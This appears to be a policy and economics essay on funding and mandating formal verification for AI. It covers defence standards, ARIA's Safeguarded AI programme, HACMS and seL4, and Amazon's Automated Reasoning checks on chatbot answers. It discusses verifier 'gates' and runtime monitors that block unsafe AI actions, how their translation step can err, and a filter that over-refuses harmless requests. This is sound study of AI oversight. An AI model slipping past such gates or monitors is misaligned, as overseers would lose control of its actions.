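The British Ministry of Defence went further than the Pentagon and made formal methods compulsory. In 1989 a minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far Def Stan 00-55, the ministry's new standard for safety-critical software, would require them (Hansard, 1989). *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* traces the controversy that followed, up to the interim standard of 1991. The interim standard mandated formal methods in what Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, calls a large and influential part of British industry.

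Suppliers said that the standard required an unrealistic amount of formality. *The Value of Verification*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, describes a project that met it. The project built SHOLIS, a system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are unsafe for a helicopter to take off or land. Four engineers produced about 150 proofs about the specification and design and more than 9,000 small ones about the code. The proofs about the specification found faults more efficiently than any phase of testing. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Praxis, which wrote the software and owned the proof tools for the code, so they had an interest in the result. The authors believed in 1999 that this was the first project completed under the 1991 rules, which would mean that the mandate took about eight years to produce one finished system.

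King and colleagues left a few of the conditions unproved, including some about hardware devices that nobody could formally describe for them. The standard had made the customer pay for a proof of the software, but it had not led anyone to model the surrounding equipment. The safe limits were also an input to the software. The proofs showed that the alarm would sound when a reading passed the limit, but somebody else had to know what the limit should be.

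The ministry declared Def Stan 00-55 obsolete in 2005 and expected a companion standard to cover software. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) reports that the ministry decided to reissue it because useful guidance proved hard to find and the obsolete document was still one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. Suppliers apparently still wanted to know what evidence their customer would accept.

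### Emission limits that came before the technology

American car makers faced a more successful mandate. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress ordered them to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by about 90 per cent by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by a similar amount by 1976. No manufacturer could do this at the time. The penalty was up to $10,000 for each car that did not comply.

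The Environmental Protection Agency delayed the first deadline by a year after a court case, but it set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 models had catalytic converters. Congress allowed more time in 1977. New cars met the hydrocarbon limit in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, but did not meet the original limit for nitrogen oxides until the 1990s. Despite these delays, the law put a new technology in nearly every American car within a few years.

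Congress could set a limit and let the manufacturers find a way to meet it, because an inspector could check the result by running a car on rollers and measuring its exhaust. Nobody can measure whether an AI-controlled dam will fail less than once in 5,000 years, so a regulator has to decide in advance what sort of argument would be convincing. To do that, it needs to understand technology that doesn't exist yet. The car makers also had to comply to sell anywhere in the United States, whereas the Orange Book mattered mainly for sales to the government. And chemists already knew how to make catalysts that cleaned exhaust gas, so the remaining problems were mostly cost, durability and the lead in petrol. Engineers similarly know how to build gates for tanks and trains, but they don't know how to build one for an AI that designs medicines.

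### The circle inside the law

A regulator can't sensibly require something that nobody can supply. Kuhn, Chandramouli and Butler (2002), in a report for the US standards institute NIST, quoted the Defense Department's advice that a formal proof of correctness would be the most effective way to check a simulation model, but that the difficulty was obtaining one. A government that required such a proof anyway would either ban the AI system altogether or, more probably, grant exemptions until the rule had no effect.

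Existing laws avoid the problem by referring to current practice. Under the EU Act, providers must meet the requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Illinois Act refers to industry-consensus best practices and accepted auditing standards. These phrases keep a law up to date without a new vote, but they make it follow the industry. A gate becomes part of the state of the art once enough firms use gates, but the mandate was supposed to get firms to start using them. The missing-user problem then reappears, with modellers waiting for a clause from a standards committee that won't write it until it has seen a working model.

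This objection applies fully only where no model exists, as with the uses of AI that worry people most. Models already exist for railway signalling and simple water tanks, so a regulator could require a gate for them now and firms could supply it.

### Staged duties

A legislature can pass a requirement that takes effect only once someone has shown that compliance is possible. California did this in 1960 with a law requiring exhaust controls on new cars once the state had certified two workable devices. The car makers said they would not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state certified four devices from outside firms, which triggered the requirement for 1966 models. The car makers then found that they could meet that date.

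A similar rule for AI might require every AI that controls a water network to have a gate within three years of an independent panel approving a world model for such networks. In the earlier example, the modeller needed to be 78 per cent confident that a gate builder would follow, and a credible law could provide that confidence.

In the Californian case, the car makers met the rule by modifying their own engines, so the outside firms that had triggered it did not get the business. Similarly, if a firm spent £40 million on a world model, AI developers might satisfy the new duty with a cheaper model of their own. The firm would need a licence fee or a prize to be sure of recovering its costs. AI developers would also have a reason to hope that no model ever passed.

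Deadlines can also slip, as they did for American cars and for the EU's high-risk duties. If the modeller thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the legislature will abandon the duty, it can't be much more than 60 per cent confident of finding a buyer, which is not enough for it to build the model.

### Credit for formal evidence

A regulator can instead make the proof optional and specify what other work it replaces, so that a firm that can't produce one can submit tests as before. Aviation engineers asked for something like this before they had their formal methods supplement. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) quotes a complaint that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project and no well-documented way to take a proof through certification. According to Escher Technologies, which sells verification tools, British defence rules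 moved in the same direction and came to state that analytical evidence should provide the primary argument in a safety case.

The credit can't be worth more than the work it saves. The water company's exemption from the test programme is worth £300,000 a year. A firm that must drive hundreds of millions of miles to test a car would save far more. But the EU and Illinois rules mostly require documents, audits and moderate testing, and a proof that spared a developer some of that work would not save enough to pay for a model. Credit would therefore work best if regulators first required more testing, which AI firms would resist.

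### Liability and insurance

If courts make a firm pay for the accidents its AI causes, the firm or its insurer has a reason to pay for preventing them. Suppose an accident would cost £500 million and a gate reduces its yearly chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss falls from £500,000 to £50,000 a year, so an insurer could reduce the annual premium by £450,000. At that rate, one company would need about 89 years to recover a £40 million modelling cost. A hundred similar companies sharing the model would together save £45 million in the first year, although their networks might differ too much for them to share the whole model.

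The incentive is weaker when the damage exceeds what the firm could pay. A company with assets of £100 million can lose no more than that, so the gate reduces its expected loss by only £90,000 a year. Compulsory insurance would solve this if insurers were willing to cover the full amount.

Insurers would also need some basis for the figure of 1 in 10,000, and they have no long record of claims against AI-controlled water networks. They had a similar difficulty with hurricanes. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992 caused losses far beyond what many of them had expected, they came to rely on commercial catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of storms and estimate the damage. This market for models of the physical world arose without gated AI. But to set a premium, an insurer mainly needs a good estimate of the losses and how widely they might vary, which a simulator provides more cheaply than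 a formal model.

Liability law can create the same circle. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, treat software as a product. In most cases they let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. If somebody published a good world model, manufacturers would lose this defence for any defect the model could reveal, so they would have a reason to use the model. Until then, the defence protects them from liability for those defects.

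### Public procurement

A public body that buys AI for its own dams, trains or ships can require a formal model in the contract and pay for it, so the supplier does not have to rely on later demand. The Ministry of Defence got its proofs for SHOLIS this way, and RATP got them for line 14. Both were buying a particular system for equipment they ran, and they could hold their suppliers to the requirement. The Orange Book aimed to use government purchases to change products that manufacturers sold to everyone, which needs far more buying power.

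Procurement has not yet spread formal methods through the US armed forces. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* reports that many of the tools the agency funded have reached the services, but that "broad adoption is needed". Officials who run tenders have budgets and delivery dates to meet, and in the tenders of the 1980s, requirements for proof easily gave way to these pressures.

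A public water utility could avoid part of the problem by buying the model separately from the AI. It has the pipes, the pumps and the demand records, so it is well placed to commission and validate the model. It could then publish the interface to its gate and invite AI developers to compete to run the network behind it. No developer could dictate terms to the modeller, and the utility could change developers without paying for the model again. It would still have to persuade its auditors that one network justifies the whole modelling cost.

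## Public research funding in place of a market

A water utility that commissions a formal model has to justify the cost by the benefits to its own network. A research funder doesn't have to recover the cost through operations or sales, so it can pay for a model years before anyone wants to buy one. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund research at the edge of what is possible, has come closest to trying this, with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. One of ARIA's conditions for a programme, repeated in Ammann's 2026 thesis, is that the work would be unlikely to succeed without ARIA.

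### What a grant can buy

In the earlier example, a firm that spends £40 million on a model must be 78 per cent sure that a gate builder will follow. A public funder can fund the model at a lower probability, because it can count the gate builder's gain as well as the modeller's. If a gate follows, the model and gate together are worth £100 million, or £70 million after the gate's cost of £30 million. If no gate follows, the model is worth £5 million. Where p is the probability that a gate follows, the funder breaks even when 70p + 5(1 − p) = 40, which gives a p of about 54 per cent. If the gate would also bring benefits worth £40 million to people who pay nothing, such as people living below a dam, the threshold falls to 33 per cent.

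A funder can also pay to find out what p is. Suppose p starts at 40 per cent and the model would have no wider benefits. Building the model at once would lose an expected 9. But if a pilot costing 5 could reveal whether a gate builder would follow, the funder would build the model only if the answer was yes, and would expect to gain 0.4 × 30 − 5, or 7. No real pilot is that reliable, but a few dozen interviews with grid operators cost far less than a model of the grid and may be enough to show that the operators would never use one.

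Under either calculation, someone still has to build the gate. A funder that pays for a model because it hopes for gated AI still depends on p, though it can accept a lower p than a firm can.

### The 2024 plan

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, divided the work into three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs. A new machine-learning team would train AI systems to use the tools. Application teams would then try the results on real problems.

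ARIA intended its largest single award, £18 million for machine learning, to go to one non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA: Safeguarded AI* lists £14.2 million for the software platform and its user interfaces, with a decision after 12 months on whether each project should continue.

The applications call of August 2024 dealt most directly with missing users. In it, Dalrymple set out to refute the claim that gated AI would give customers no economic benefit beyond what they already got from ordinary AI. He offered £5.4 million to about ten teams on two tracks, one for product developers and one for their possible customers, such as a grid operator or a drug company. The customers did not have to build anything, but would explain their needs to developers in the same industry and supply data. ARIA would fund both tracks,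 so a customer did not have to believe in the product before helping to design it.

These pilots were to last 12 to 15 months. The teams would write models and specifications by hand, or find existing ones, and arrange them from simple to complex. A team working on a power grid might start with three generators and end with three hundred. The tool builders would use the same problems as benchmarks, so they would learn early if their language could not express something a real operator cared about. Each team also had to measure how well current practice worked and describe a believable route to deployment.

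ARIA would then choose two to four teams for a second round of full-time work. The budget for this round is £8.4 million in the call's summary but £8.2 million later in the document. The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using the system in daily work by 2028, in a field where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds.

The pilots were a sensible way to find out about demand, because they cost about £540,000 a team and one could fail without much loss. But a customer that ARIA pays to take part has not shown that it would pay for a model itself. Only the second round, with a product in use, could have tested that.

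The University of Oxford led two of the projects that ARIA chose (University of Oxford, 2025). In one, the team set out to model business processes as sequences of steps with probabilities attached. They planned to check the AI systems that run these processes using PRISM, a program that calculates the chance of a given outcome in such a model. In another project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains.

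Dalrymple deliberately excluded verified software. He considered it highly suitable for a simple kind of gate, because the world model is already implicit in the logic of the specification. A proof that a program sorts a list correctly, for example, needs no model of the physical or social world. But AI researchers already regarded verified software as possible and valuable, and ARIA wanted to change people's minds. In the terms of the missing-user argument, software already had users, so he directed the money to fields without them.

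### Two cancellations

ARIA stopped the machine-learning award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA that he had told colleagues he would more likely than not reject every applicant. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the skills the team was supposed to develop would soon emerge without public money. The agency's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and its chief executive agreed.

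In the example's terms, ARIA was about to subsidise part of G, the cost of the gate, when AI companies were already reducing it for their own reasons. Few people would argue for such a grant, and ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

A few months later, ARIA cancelled the second round of applications in physical industries. It let the pilots run to their planned end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. ARIA explained that it had originally wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. Customers would get AI whose work had passed through a gate, without access to the risky system behind it. This plan depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA said events had falsified.

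In the tank example, a water company could still buy a gated controller and be sure that its own AI would not empty the tank. But if anyone can use a powerful ungated AI, an attacker can use one to break into the company's network and open the valve without going through the gate.

Dalrymple then became an adviser to the programme, and Ammann succeeded him as director. In her thesis of May 2026, she gave the further reason that governments were less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper workflow, and she made cybersecurity the first application.

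| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | £18m to one non-profit | Cancelled; the money went to tools |
| Pilots in physical industries | £5.4m | Went ahead |
| Second round in physical industries | £8.2m or £8.4m | Cancelled |
| Cybersecurity | Excluded | £22m for eight projects |

ARIA is therefore spending more on cybersecurity than it had planned to spend on both rounds of physical applications together.

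### The cybersecurity projects

ARIA's May 2026 call offered £20 million, mostly to "blue teams". Each blue team would get about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build an important piece of security software and prove key properties of it. An independent "red team" would get £2 million to £3 million to attack the results. The red team replaced the customers for whom ARIA had reserved the second track in 2024.

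The teams work in eight-week cycles. For six weeks a blue team builds something and proves it against a written specification and a list of attacks it should resist. A red team, which can see the work throughout, then has a week to break in. In the last week the blue team studies the attacks and agrees on its next target with ARIA. The red team is useful because a proof doesn't cover attacks that the specification omits. For instance, the red team may find that a program with a valid proof accepts commands from anyone who guesses the administrator's password.

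ARIA expected each team to have two to four people and to spend an average of up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. A project running from 1 September 2026 to November 2027 would have time for about eight cycles, so its computing could cost up to £1.6 million, or roughly half of the award. Teams will spend much of the money that would once have paid for proof experts on AI systems that search for proofs.

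ARIA chose eight projects and raised the total to £22 million. It says they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call remains open to further blue teams, and according to Innovate UK Business Connect, applicants in the first of these later rounds would hear by 30 November 2026. A team that started on time finished its first cycle only at the end of October, so the projects can be judged by their choice of targets, but it is too early to judge much by their results.

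Those targets can protect physical systems without a model of them. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose operators now use the internet to send messages that used to travel along private wires. A firewall controls which messages may pass. Its specification might be that a message passes only if it has the right format and a valid signature from the control room, which can be checked without knowing, for example, how much water is in a tank.

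The firewall is much easier to specify than a gate, but it checks much less. If the AI in the control room sends a correctly signed order to close the inlet when the tank is nearly empty, the firewall will let it through. To reject that order, it would need the current level, the range of demand and the two inequalities, which together are the formal world model.

The projects could still lead towards physical models, starting with the hardware that runs the software. A proof about a program's source code assumes that the compiler translates it correctly and that the processor does what its manual describes. ARIA notes in its call that these manuals are often hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that are discovered when two manufacturers interpret them differently. A team that wants its proof to cover the processor therefore needs a formal model of the processor. Chips are physical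 objects, but unlike a river or a city's demand for water, they have designers who can say what rules they were made to follow.

### What the change of course shows

ARIA had planned to use the results of its pilots to decide on the second round, but it cancelled that round, citing the speed of AI progress, the open availability of risky systems and the poorer prospects for international agreement. None of these reasons came from the pilots, so ARIA's account does not support the conclusion that it looked for users of formal models in physical industries, found none and retreated to software. There is about as much evidence on the claim that gated AI adds no economic value as there was in 2024, because ARIA dropped the experiment designed to test it.

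The stated reasons have some connection with demand, though. Dalrymple also said that the programme needed to make an impact sooner and that feedback arrives much faster in information technology. A team can verify a library, publish it and see within weeks whether programmers adopt it, whereas a grid operator would need years to validate a model and satisfy its regulator. A funder that needs results soon will prefer fields where people already know what they would do with a proof, even if it is confident of long-term demand elsewhere.

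The third reason is even closer to the missing-user argument. ARIA was supposed to go first, so that nobody had to wait for the gate builders. The original programme was worth funding partly because it might persuade governments and companies to adopt gates, and so raise p. Once Ammann thought timely agreement was less likely, she had less reason to pay for models whose main use was behind a gate. In the example, a funder with a threshold of 54 per cent should stop if its estimate of p drops from 60 to 40 per cent. ARIA never published such a figure, but its decision follows the same logic.

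That is an argument for spending less on physical models, but it does not by itself show that software verification needed ARIA's help. Dalrymple's reason for leaving software verification out has become stronger since 2024. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, names three start-ups in the same business. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that another, Harmonic, raised $120 million in a single round and extended its mathematical AI to C programs and chip designs. That round was more than four times ARIA's whole cybersecurity budget.

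ARIA can answer that investors will pay for proofs they can sell, but may not pay for a firewall for an old water works or an independent team of attackers to test it. In its call, ARIA also values a robust solution to cyberattacks at £1 trillion a year or more worldwide. It starts from the European Commission's estimate that cybercrime cost about £5 trillion in 2020, and attributes 30 to 40 per cent of that to attacks that need no trickery or tampering with suppliers. Most of the benefit would go to people who never paid for a proof, which is the usual argument for public funding. But the figure is for ending all such attacks, and £22 million will pay for only a few components. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that advocates of the physical models take the cost from a small problem and the benefit from a large one also applies here.

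The better argument for the new plan is that it could lower K, the modelling cost. Ammann wants the tools to support many kinds of model in one underlying language, so that an engineer could combine models of a program, a motor and the weather. She compares this goal to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970 and which later became the basis for the query language SQL. The platform would resemble a database in which saving a claim and checking its proof are the same operation. Many AI agents could work on copies of a large model at once, and the platform would block any merge that broke something already proved.

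If this works, a later modeller of a water network would have much better tools to start with. The comparison with databases is less encouraging about demand. When Codd wrote his paper, banks and airlines already had huge files of records and were paying programmers to search them, so a better method already had potential customers. Few organisations have formal world models that they are struggling to store.

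ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the theory work in detail, from a core representation for the whole programme to ways of describing concurrent events as world models. Most of these projects develop languages and proof methods, which lower the cost of modelling in general. Somebody still has to pay for the measurements, interviews and validation needed to model a particular grid.

### What HACMS proved, and who used it

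ARIA's main precedent is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The HACMS teams used components with machine-checked proofs to rebuild the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

One of these components was seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices, and a microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. Researchers at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian institute, had finished the main proof of seL4 in 2009. The proof showed that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows. On the helicopter, seL4 kept less trusted programs, such as the camera software, apart from the flight controls.

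DARPA hired red teams to attack the vehicles. They easily took over the original quadcopter but failed against the rebuilt one. In a test on the helicopter, the attackers started with control of one part of the onboard computer and could not get from there to the rest. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, treats these results as proof that the method works. They are strong evidence that it keeps intruders out, since the attackers were experts and knew how the system worked. The attackers did not test whether the helicopter would avoid a hillside, so the results are not evidence about that.

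HACMS was also part of a longer history that supports the case for public funding. Australia paid for the proof of the seL4 kernel before there was any large customer. Three years later an American agency became an important early user, and companies in defence and the car industry have since built products on seL4. A single investor probably would not have waited that long for a return, and could not have charged for seL4's code because it is free for anyone to use.

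Adoption beyond those specialists has been slow. Ammann acknowledges that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument" and never became an industry standard, and DARPA has said much the same about the use of its tools in the armed forces. Ammann blames the cost. The proof of seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person per year. At that rate a program of a million lines would need about 2,900 person-years, and in practice more, because proofs become harder as the parts of a program interact. HACMS persuaded people that verified systems could resist attack, but building another one remained expensive.

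ARIA is betting that AI has removed this obstacle. That is more plausible than it was in 2017, and the 123 libraries are a good sign. But Galois' experience suggests that lowering the cost exposes another obstacle, the lack of agreed specifications, and Ammann concedes that getting these right for a real system remains hard. The specification of seL4 was manageable because a microkernel does very little, and its designers had written the kernel with the proof in mind.

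DARPA belongs to the Department of Defense, which buys helicopters and can require suppliers to use what DARPA has developed. ARIA lacks this advantage because its sponsor, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, runs no power grid or ambulance service. If DARPA struggles to get its tools into wide use even with this advantage, ARIA will probably find it harder.

### Other public programmes

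DARPA's current programme, PROVERS, continues in the same direction. It aims to let ordinary engineers use formal tools and to keep proofs valid as programmers change the code. It focuses more on using and maintaining verified software than on first demonstrating it, which suggests that DARPA sees upkeep as one reason earlier successes did not spread.

An earlier DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy, which began in 2017, was closer to the world-model proposal because it dealt with vehicles that use machine learning. In one test case, an aircraft steered itself along a taxiway using a neural network that estimated its position from camera images. Researchers added monitors that could stop the aircraft when the network seemed unreliable. As in most work on runtime assurance, the people who supplied the monitors worked alongside the people who supplied the vehicle. A programme manager can bring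 both groups together under one contract, which solves the coordination problem until the contract ends.

Some European programmes ask users to contribute money. In rail research, manufacturers and train operators belong to the public partnership that distributes the EU's funds, and they cover part of the cost. Britain did something similar with Digital Security by Design, an initiative to prevent common attacks through processor design. According to ITPro's *UK gov awards £10 million to cutting-edge security-by-design projects*, the government put in £70 million and private companies £117 million. The chip designer Arm built the prototype. Researchers could prove an important security property of its design because Arm already kept a machine-readable description of its processors for its own use.

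Private contributions help a funder judge whether research will have users. A company that pays £1.67 for every public pound presumably expects to use the result, which a funder can't infer from a company's willingness to attend workshops. But matched funding goes to industries that already have interested firms. Rail and chips, for example, already had users for formal models. A funder that had required matching money for a formal model of an epidemic would probably have funded nothing.

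Governments can also promise to buy. Britain's £180 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Programme makes the state an early customer for small AI companies, which test their products in public services and keep the intellectual property, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Its first two contracts, worth £3.1 million and £2 million according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*, are for military AI systems and cheaper computing. Neither is for a formal model, but the same arrangement could complement a research grant. For example, ARIA could pay for the first model of a hospital's drug supply while a health authority agreed in advance to use a gated AI that met a stated standard. The modeller would have a reason to finish the work and keep it up to date after the grant ran out.

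### After the funding ends

ARIA's programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, before the year in which ARIA originally hoped to have an operator using the system. Ammann still intends to extend the work from software to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and has left open whether to hold another applications call in 2027. Even if she does, a team that starts then will have only months for work that the cancelled round would have allowed a year or two to complete.

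The end of funding affects software and physical models differently. A proof about a particular version of a program remains valid as long as that version runs on the hardware the proof assumes. If programmers change the code, they know they have changed it and can rerun the proof. A model of a water network can become false without anyone editing it, because a factory opens or summers get hotter. Suppose nobody is checking the model, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that such a change breaks an assumption. After five years the chance that the model is still right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, and the gate will still accept proofs as before.

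Somebody has to pay to check a shared model every year, and users can free-ride on this upkeep as easily as on the model's construction. A grant for construction postpones this problem and may even hide it, because a free model can attract users who would not pay to maintain it.

In 2020, supporters of the seL4 kernel set up a foundation, and companies that depend on the kernel pay it membership fees. The next year CSIRO, the Australian research agency that had taken over NICTA's work, decided to stop supporting the group that had built seL4. The University of New South Wales took the researchers in, and the foundation continued. The kernel survived the sudden loss of public support because firms already needed it, whereas a world model without users would have had nobody to argue for its funding.

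ARIA seems aware of this risk. Its call describes adoption as the ultimate test of success, and ARIA judges applicants partly on how they would get their software into use. It offers them introductions to the operators of critical infrastructure and may give extra money to a team close to deployment. Anyone can take over the open-source tools, and the application teams have a motive to maintain whatever they hope to sell.

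For physical models, a permanent public body may be a better owner than a foundation or a start-up. Britain pays the Met Office to run and improve a model of the atmosphere, which farmers, airlines and the armed forces use. Nobody expects that model to repay its cost within a three-year programme. A similar body could run a national model of the water or power network, with the network companies obliged to report changes to their networks. But people wanted forecasts from the Met Office long before it had computers to make them. A minister asked to fund a formal model of the grid indefinitely would want to know who would use it.

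## Commercial checks on language-model outputs

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a verifier that checks the answers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, against formal rules. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) introduced the product in December 2024, and AWS put it on general sale in August 2025. Customers supply the rules without a grant or a legal duty to do so. The rules describe company policies, such as who may take parental leave, rather than physical systems such as a power grid or a river. If this counts as verifier-gated AI, it is a case where the company that builds the verifier and the customers who pay for the rules are not waiting for each other.

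### From a staff handbook to a verdict

The customer uploads a document in ordinary English, such as a staff handbook. A language model extracts variables, which are facts that differ from case to case, and rules that connect them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* recommends if-then rules, such as "if an employee works full-time and has worked there long enough, then the employee is eligible for leave." The software writes the rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic and arithmetic, and can also display them in structured English.

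Someone who knows the policy then has to review the result. The software links each rule to the sentences it came from, points out rules that contradict each other, and generates situations for the reviewer to accept or reject. She can also write test questions with the answers she expects and rerun them whenever she changes a rule.

When the chatbot answers somebody, the customer's application sends the question and answer to the checking service. Several language models (three in Amazon's published tests) separately translate them into premises, which are facts about the case, and claims. By default, all the translations must agree in meaning. If they do, an SMT solver takes over. This is a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. With M for the rules, P for the premises and C for the claim, it applies two tests:

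- if M, P and "not C" cannot all be true, the claim follows from the rules and is valid;
- if M, P and C cannot all be true, the claim is invalid.

If neither test finds a contradiction, the rules neither prove nor disprove the claim. The solver then produces one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false.

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service returns findings and does not block anything. The customer's programmers have to write the gate, which may send the answer, ask the model to rewrite it, or pass the question to staff. A firm that records the findings but sends every answer anyway is using a verifier without a gate.

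### A worker with ten months' service

Suppose full-time employees with at least 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave under the handbook. A full-time worker with 10 months' service asks whether she qualifies, and the chatbot tells her she does.

The rule is "if full-time and t ≥ 12, then eligible", where t is months of service. The premises are that the employee works full-time and that t is 10, and the claim is that she is eligible. The solver does not call the claim invalid, because the rule covers only full-time employees with at least 12 months of service and so neither proves nor disproves it. A human reader assumes that everyone else is ineligible, but the solver uses only what is written down.

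The reviewer therefore has to add the converse, "if eligible, then full-time and t ≥ 12". The claim now requires 10 to be at least 12, so the solver marks it invalid and identifies the rule it breaks. The application can send that rule back to the model, which rewrites the answer to say she does not qualify yet.

Even this small policy is easy to get wrong. In AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, an example handbook requires "12+ months", but the corrected rule makes employees eligible for leave only if they have more than 12. The guide also suggests a rule that refuses leave to full-time employees with 12 months or fewer. Under those two rules, the solver would prove that a full-time employee with exactly 12 months does not qualify, although she meets the handbook's requirement.

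The solver is most useful when rules interact. An, Bayless and colleagues give an example in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Amazon's technical paper on the product. A park charges $50, with 25 per cent off in the low season. A pensioner with $35.40 gets a further 40 per cent off, but pays a $10 processing fee and 10 per cent tax, so she needs $35.75. A chatbot tells her she can't afford to go in, and two Claude models agreed when the researchers asked them to check. But the park also sells credits worth a dollar each for 60 cents. Using them reduces her discount to 25 per cent, and both models assumed that this would cost her more. The solver found that if she buys 15 credits for $9, she can get in for $35.34 in total.

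### Errors of translation and errors of proof

Wrong verdicts almost always come from the language models that translate English into logic, not from the solver. A mistake in translating the handbook can affect every later answer, while a mistake in translating a question affects only that answer. If a worker says she has been with the firm for "2 years", the model may set t, her months of service, to 2 instead of 24. The solver then correctly proves that someone with two months' service does not qualify. AWS advises customers to prevent this by describing each variable in detail, including how to convert years to months.

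Comparing several translations catches some of these mistakes. In Amazon's main test, using a single translator led to 27 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, and requiring three to agree reduced this to 10. If each had independently approved about 5 per cent of the 558 bad answers, all three would have agreed on fewer than one. Some of the 10 may come from errors in the rules, which all three translators shared and nobody had reviewed. The translators may also make mistakes on the same sentences, as Butler and Finelli feared separate teams of programmers would.

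A wrong translation can still produce the right verdict, so checking the verdict does not reliably check the translation. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a research system for checking AI agents' actions, cites work on detecting wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. If a translator subtracts two from every number, 10 months becomes 8 and the verdict is still right, but 13 becomes 11 and an eligible worker is denied leave. Amazon compares the translations themselves, which would catch this error if at least one translator got the number right.

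*Position* (2026) argues that a system remains sound when a language model translates for a formal checker, because the checker still has to certify every step. This is convincing for the paper's example of mathematics, where the theorem is usually in formal language from the start. But a worker's question is in English, and the solver can certify only the formula it receives, not the translation. *Position* also says that soundness becomes probabilistic when a language model is the judge, and the same is true when a language model decides which formula the solver checks.

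The solver may not receive all of an answer. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the solver may find the claim valid. The service will probably report the word "fake" as untranslated, and the application has to handle it.

Better translators would help, but some requirements have no agreed translation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) tested software that turns English requirements into a logic for events over time. It first removed 48 per cent of the data in the standard test sets because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. On the strictest remaining sets, the system scored 96 and 100 per cent. With driving law, the main obstacle was that the law referred to things for which the system had no variable. A company can quickly add a variable to its leave policy, but a variable for "the driver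 ahead is about to turn" is useful only if something in the car can measure it.

### What "99 per cent" measures

In Amazon's main published test, its Automated Reasoning checks recognised about 15 of every 100 correct answers from language models. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which a buyer might reasonably take to mean that the product recognises 99 of every 100.

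An and colleagues started with ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents whose answers depend on conditions. They created wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing conclusions and combining contradictory statements. The resulting test set had 377 correct answers and 186 that the system should not approve. They tested each answer three times, using rules that software had extracted and nobody had corrected.

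| Method | Wrong approvals, out of 558 | Correct answers approved, out of 1,131 | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translators agreeing | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translator | 27 | 317 | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges agreeing | 30 | 366 | 92.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 92.7% |

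The 99 per cent figure is what An and colleagues call soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. The checker wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4 per cent. A checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that their measure rewards abstaining, and they report other figures beside it. Accuracy, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.4 per cent, whereas approving every answer would have given 67 per cent.

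Soundness is still a sensible figure for a company that wants to know how often its chatbot will give a customer a wrong answer that the checker has approved. It is less useful to a customer deciding whether to trust an approved answer. The technical paper reports that 94.4 per cent of approvals were correct on this benchmark, so about one in 18 was wrong. *Prove It, Part 2*, an AWS article for start-ups by Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), gives the figure as over 99 per cent and refers readers to the technical paper. Buliani is an author of both.

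The formal check's advantage over ordinary language-model judges is also smaller than the marketing suggests. It made a third as many wrong approvals as the panel of three judges but approved fewer than half as many correct answers, so its approvals were only slightly more trustworthy. *PL-Guard* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for its research system, which filters unsafe answers using probabilistic logic. The system let through far fewer unsafe answers than a language-model judge but refused more harmless requests.

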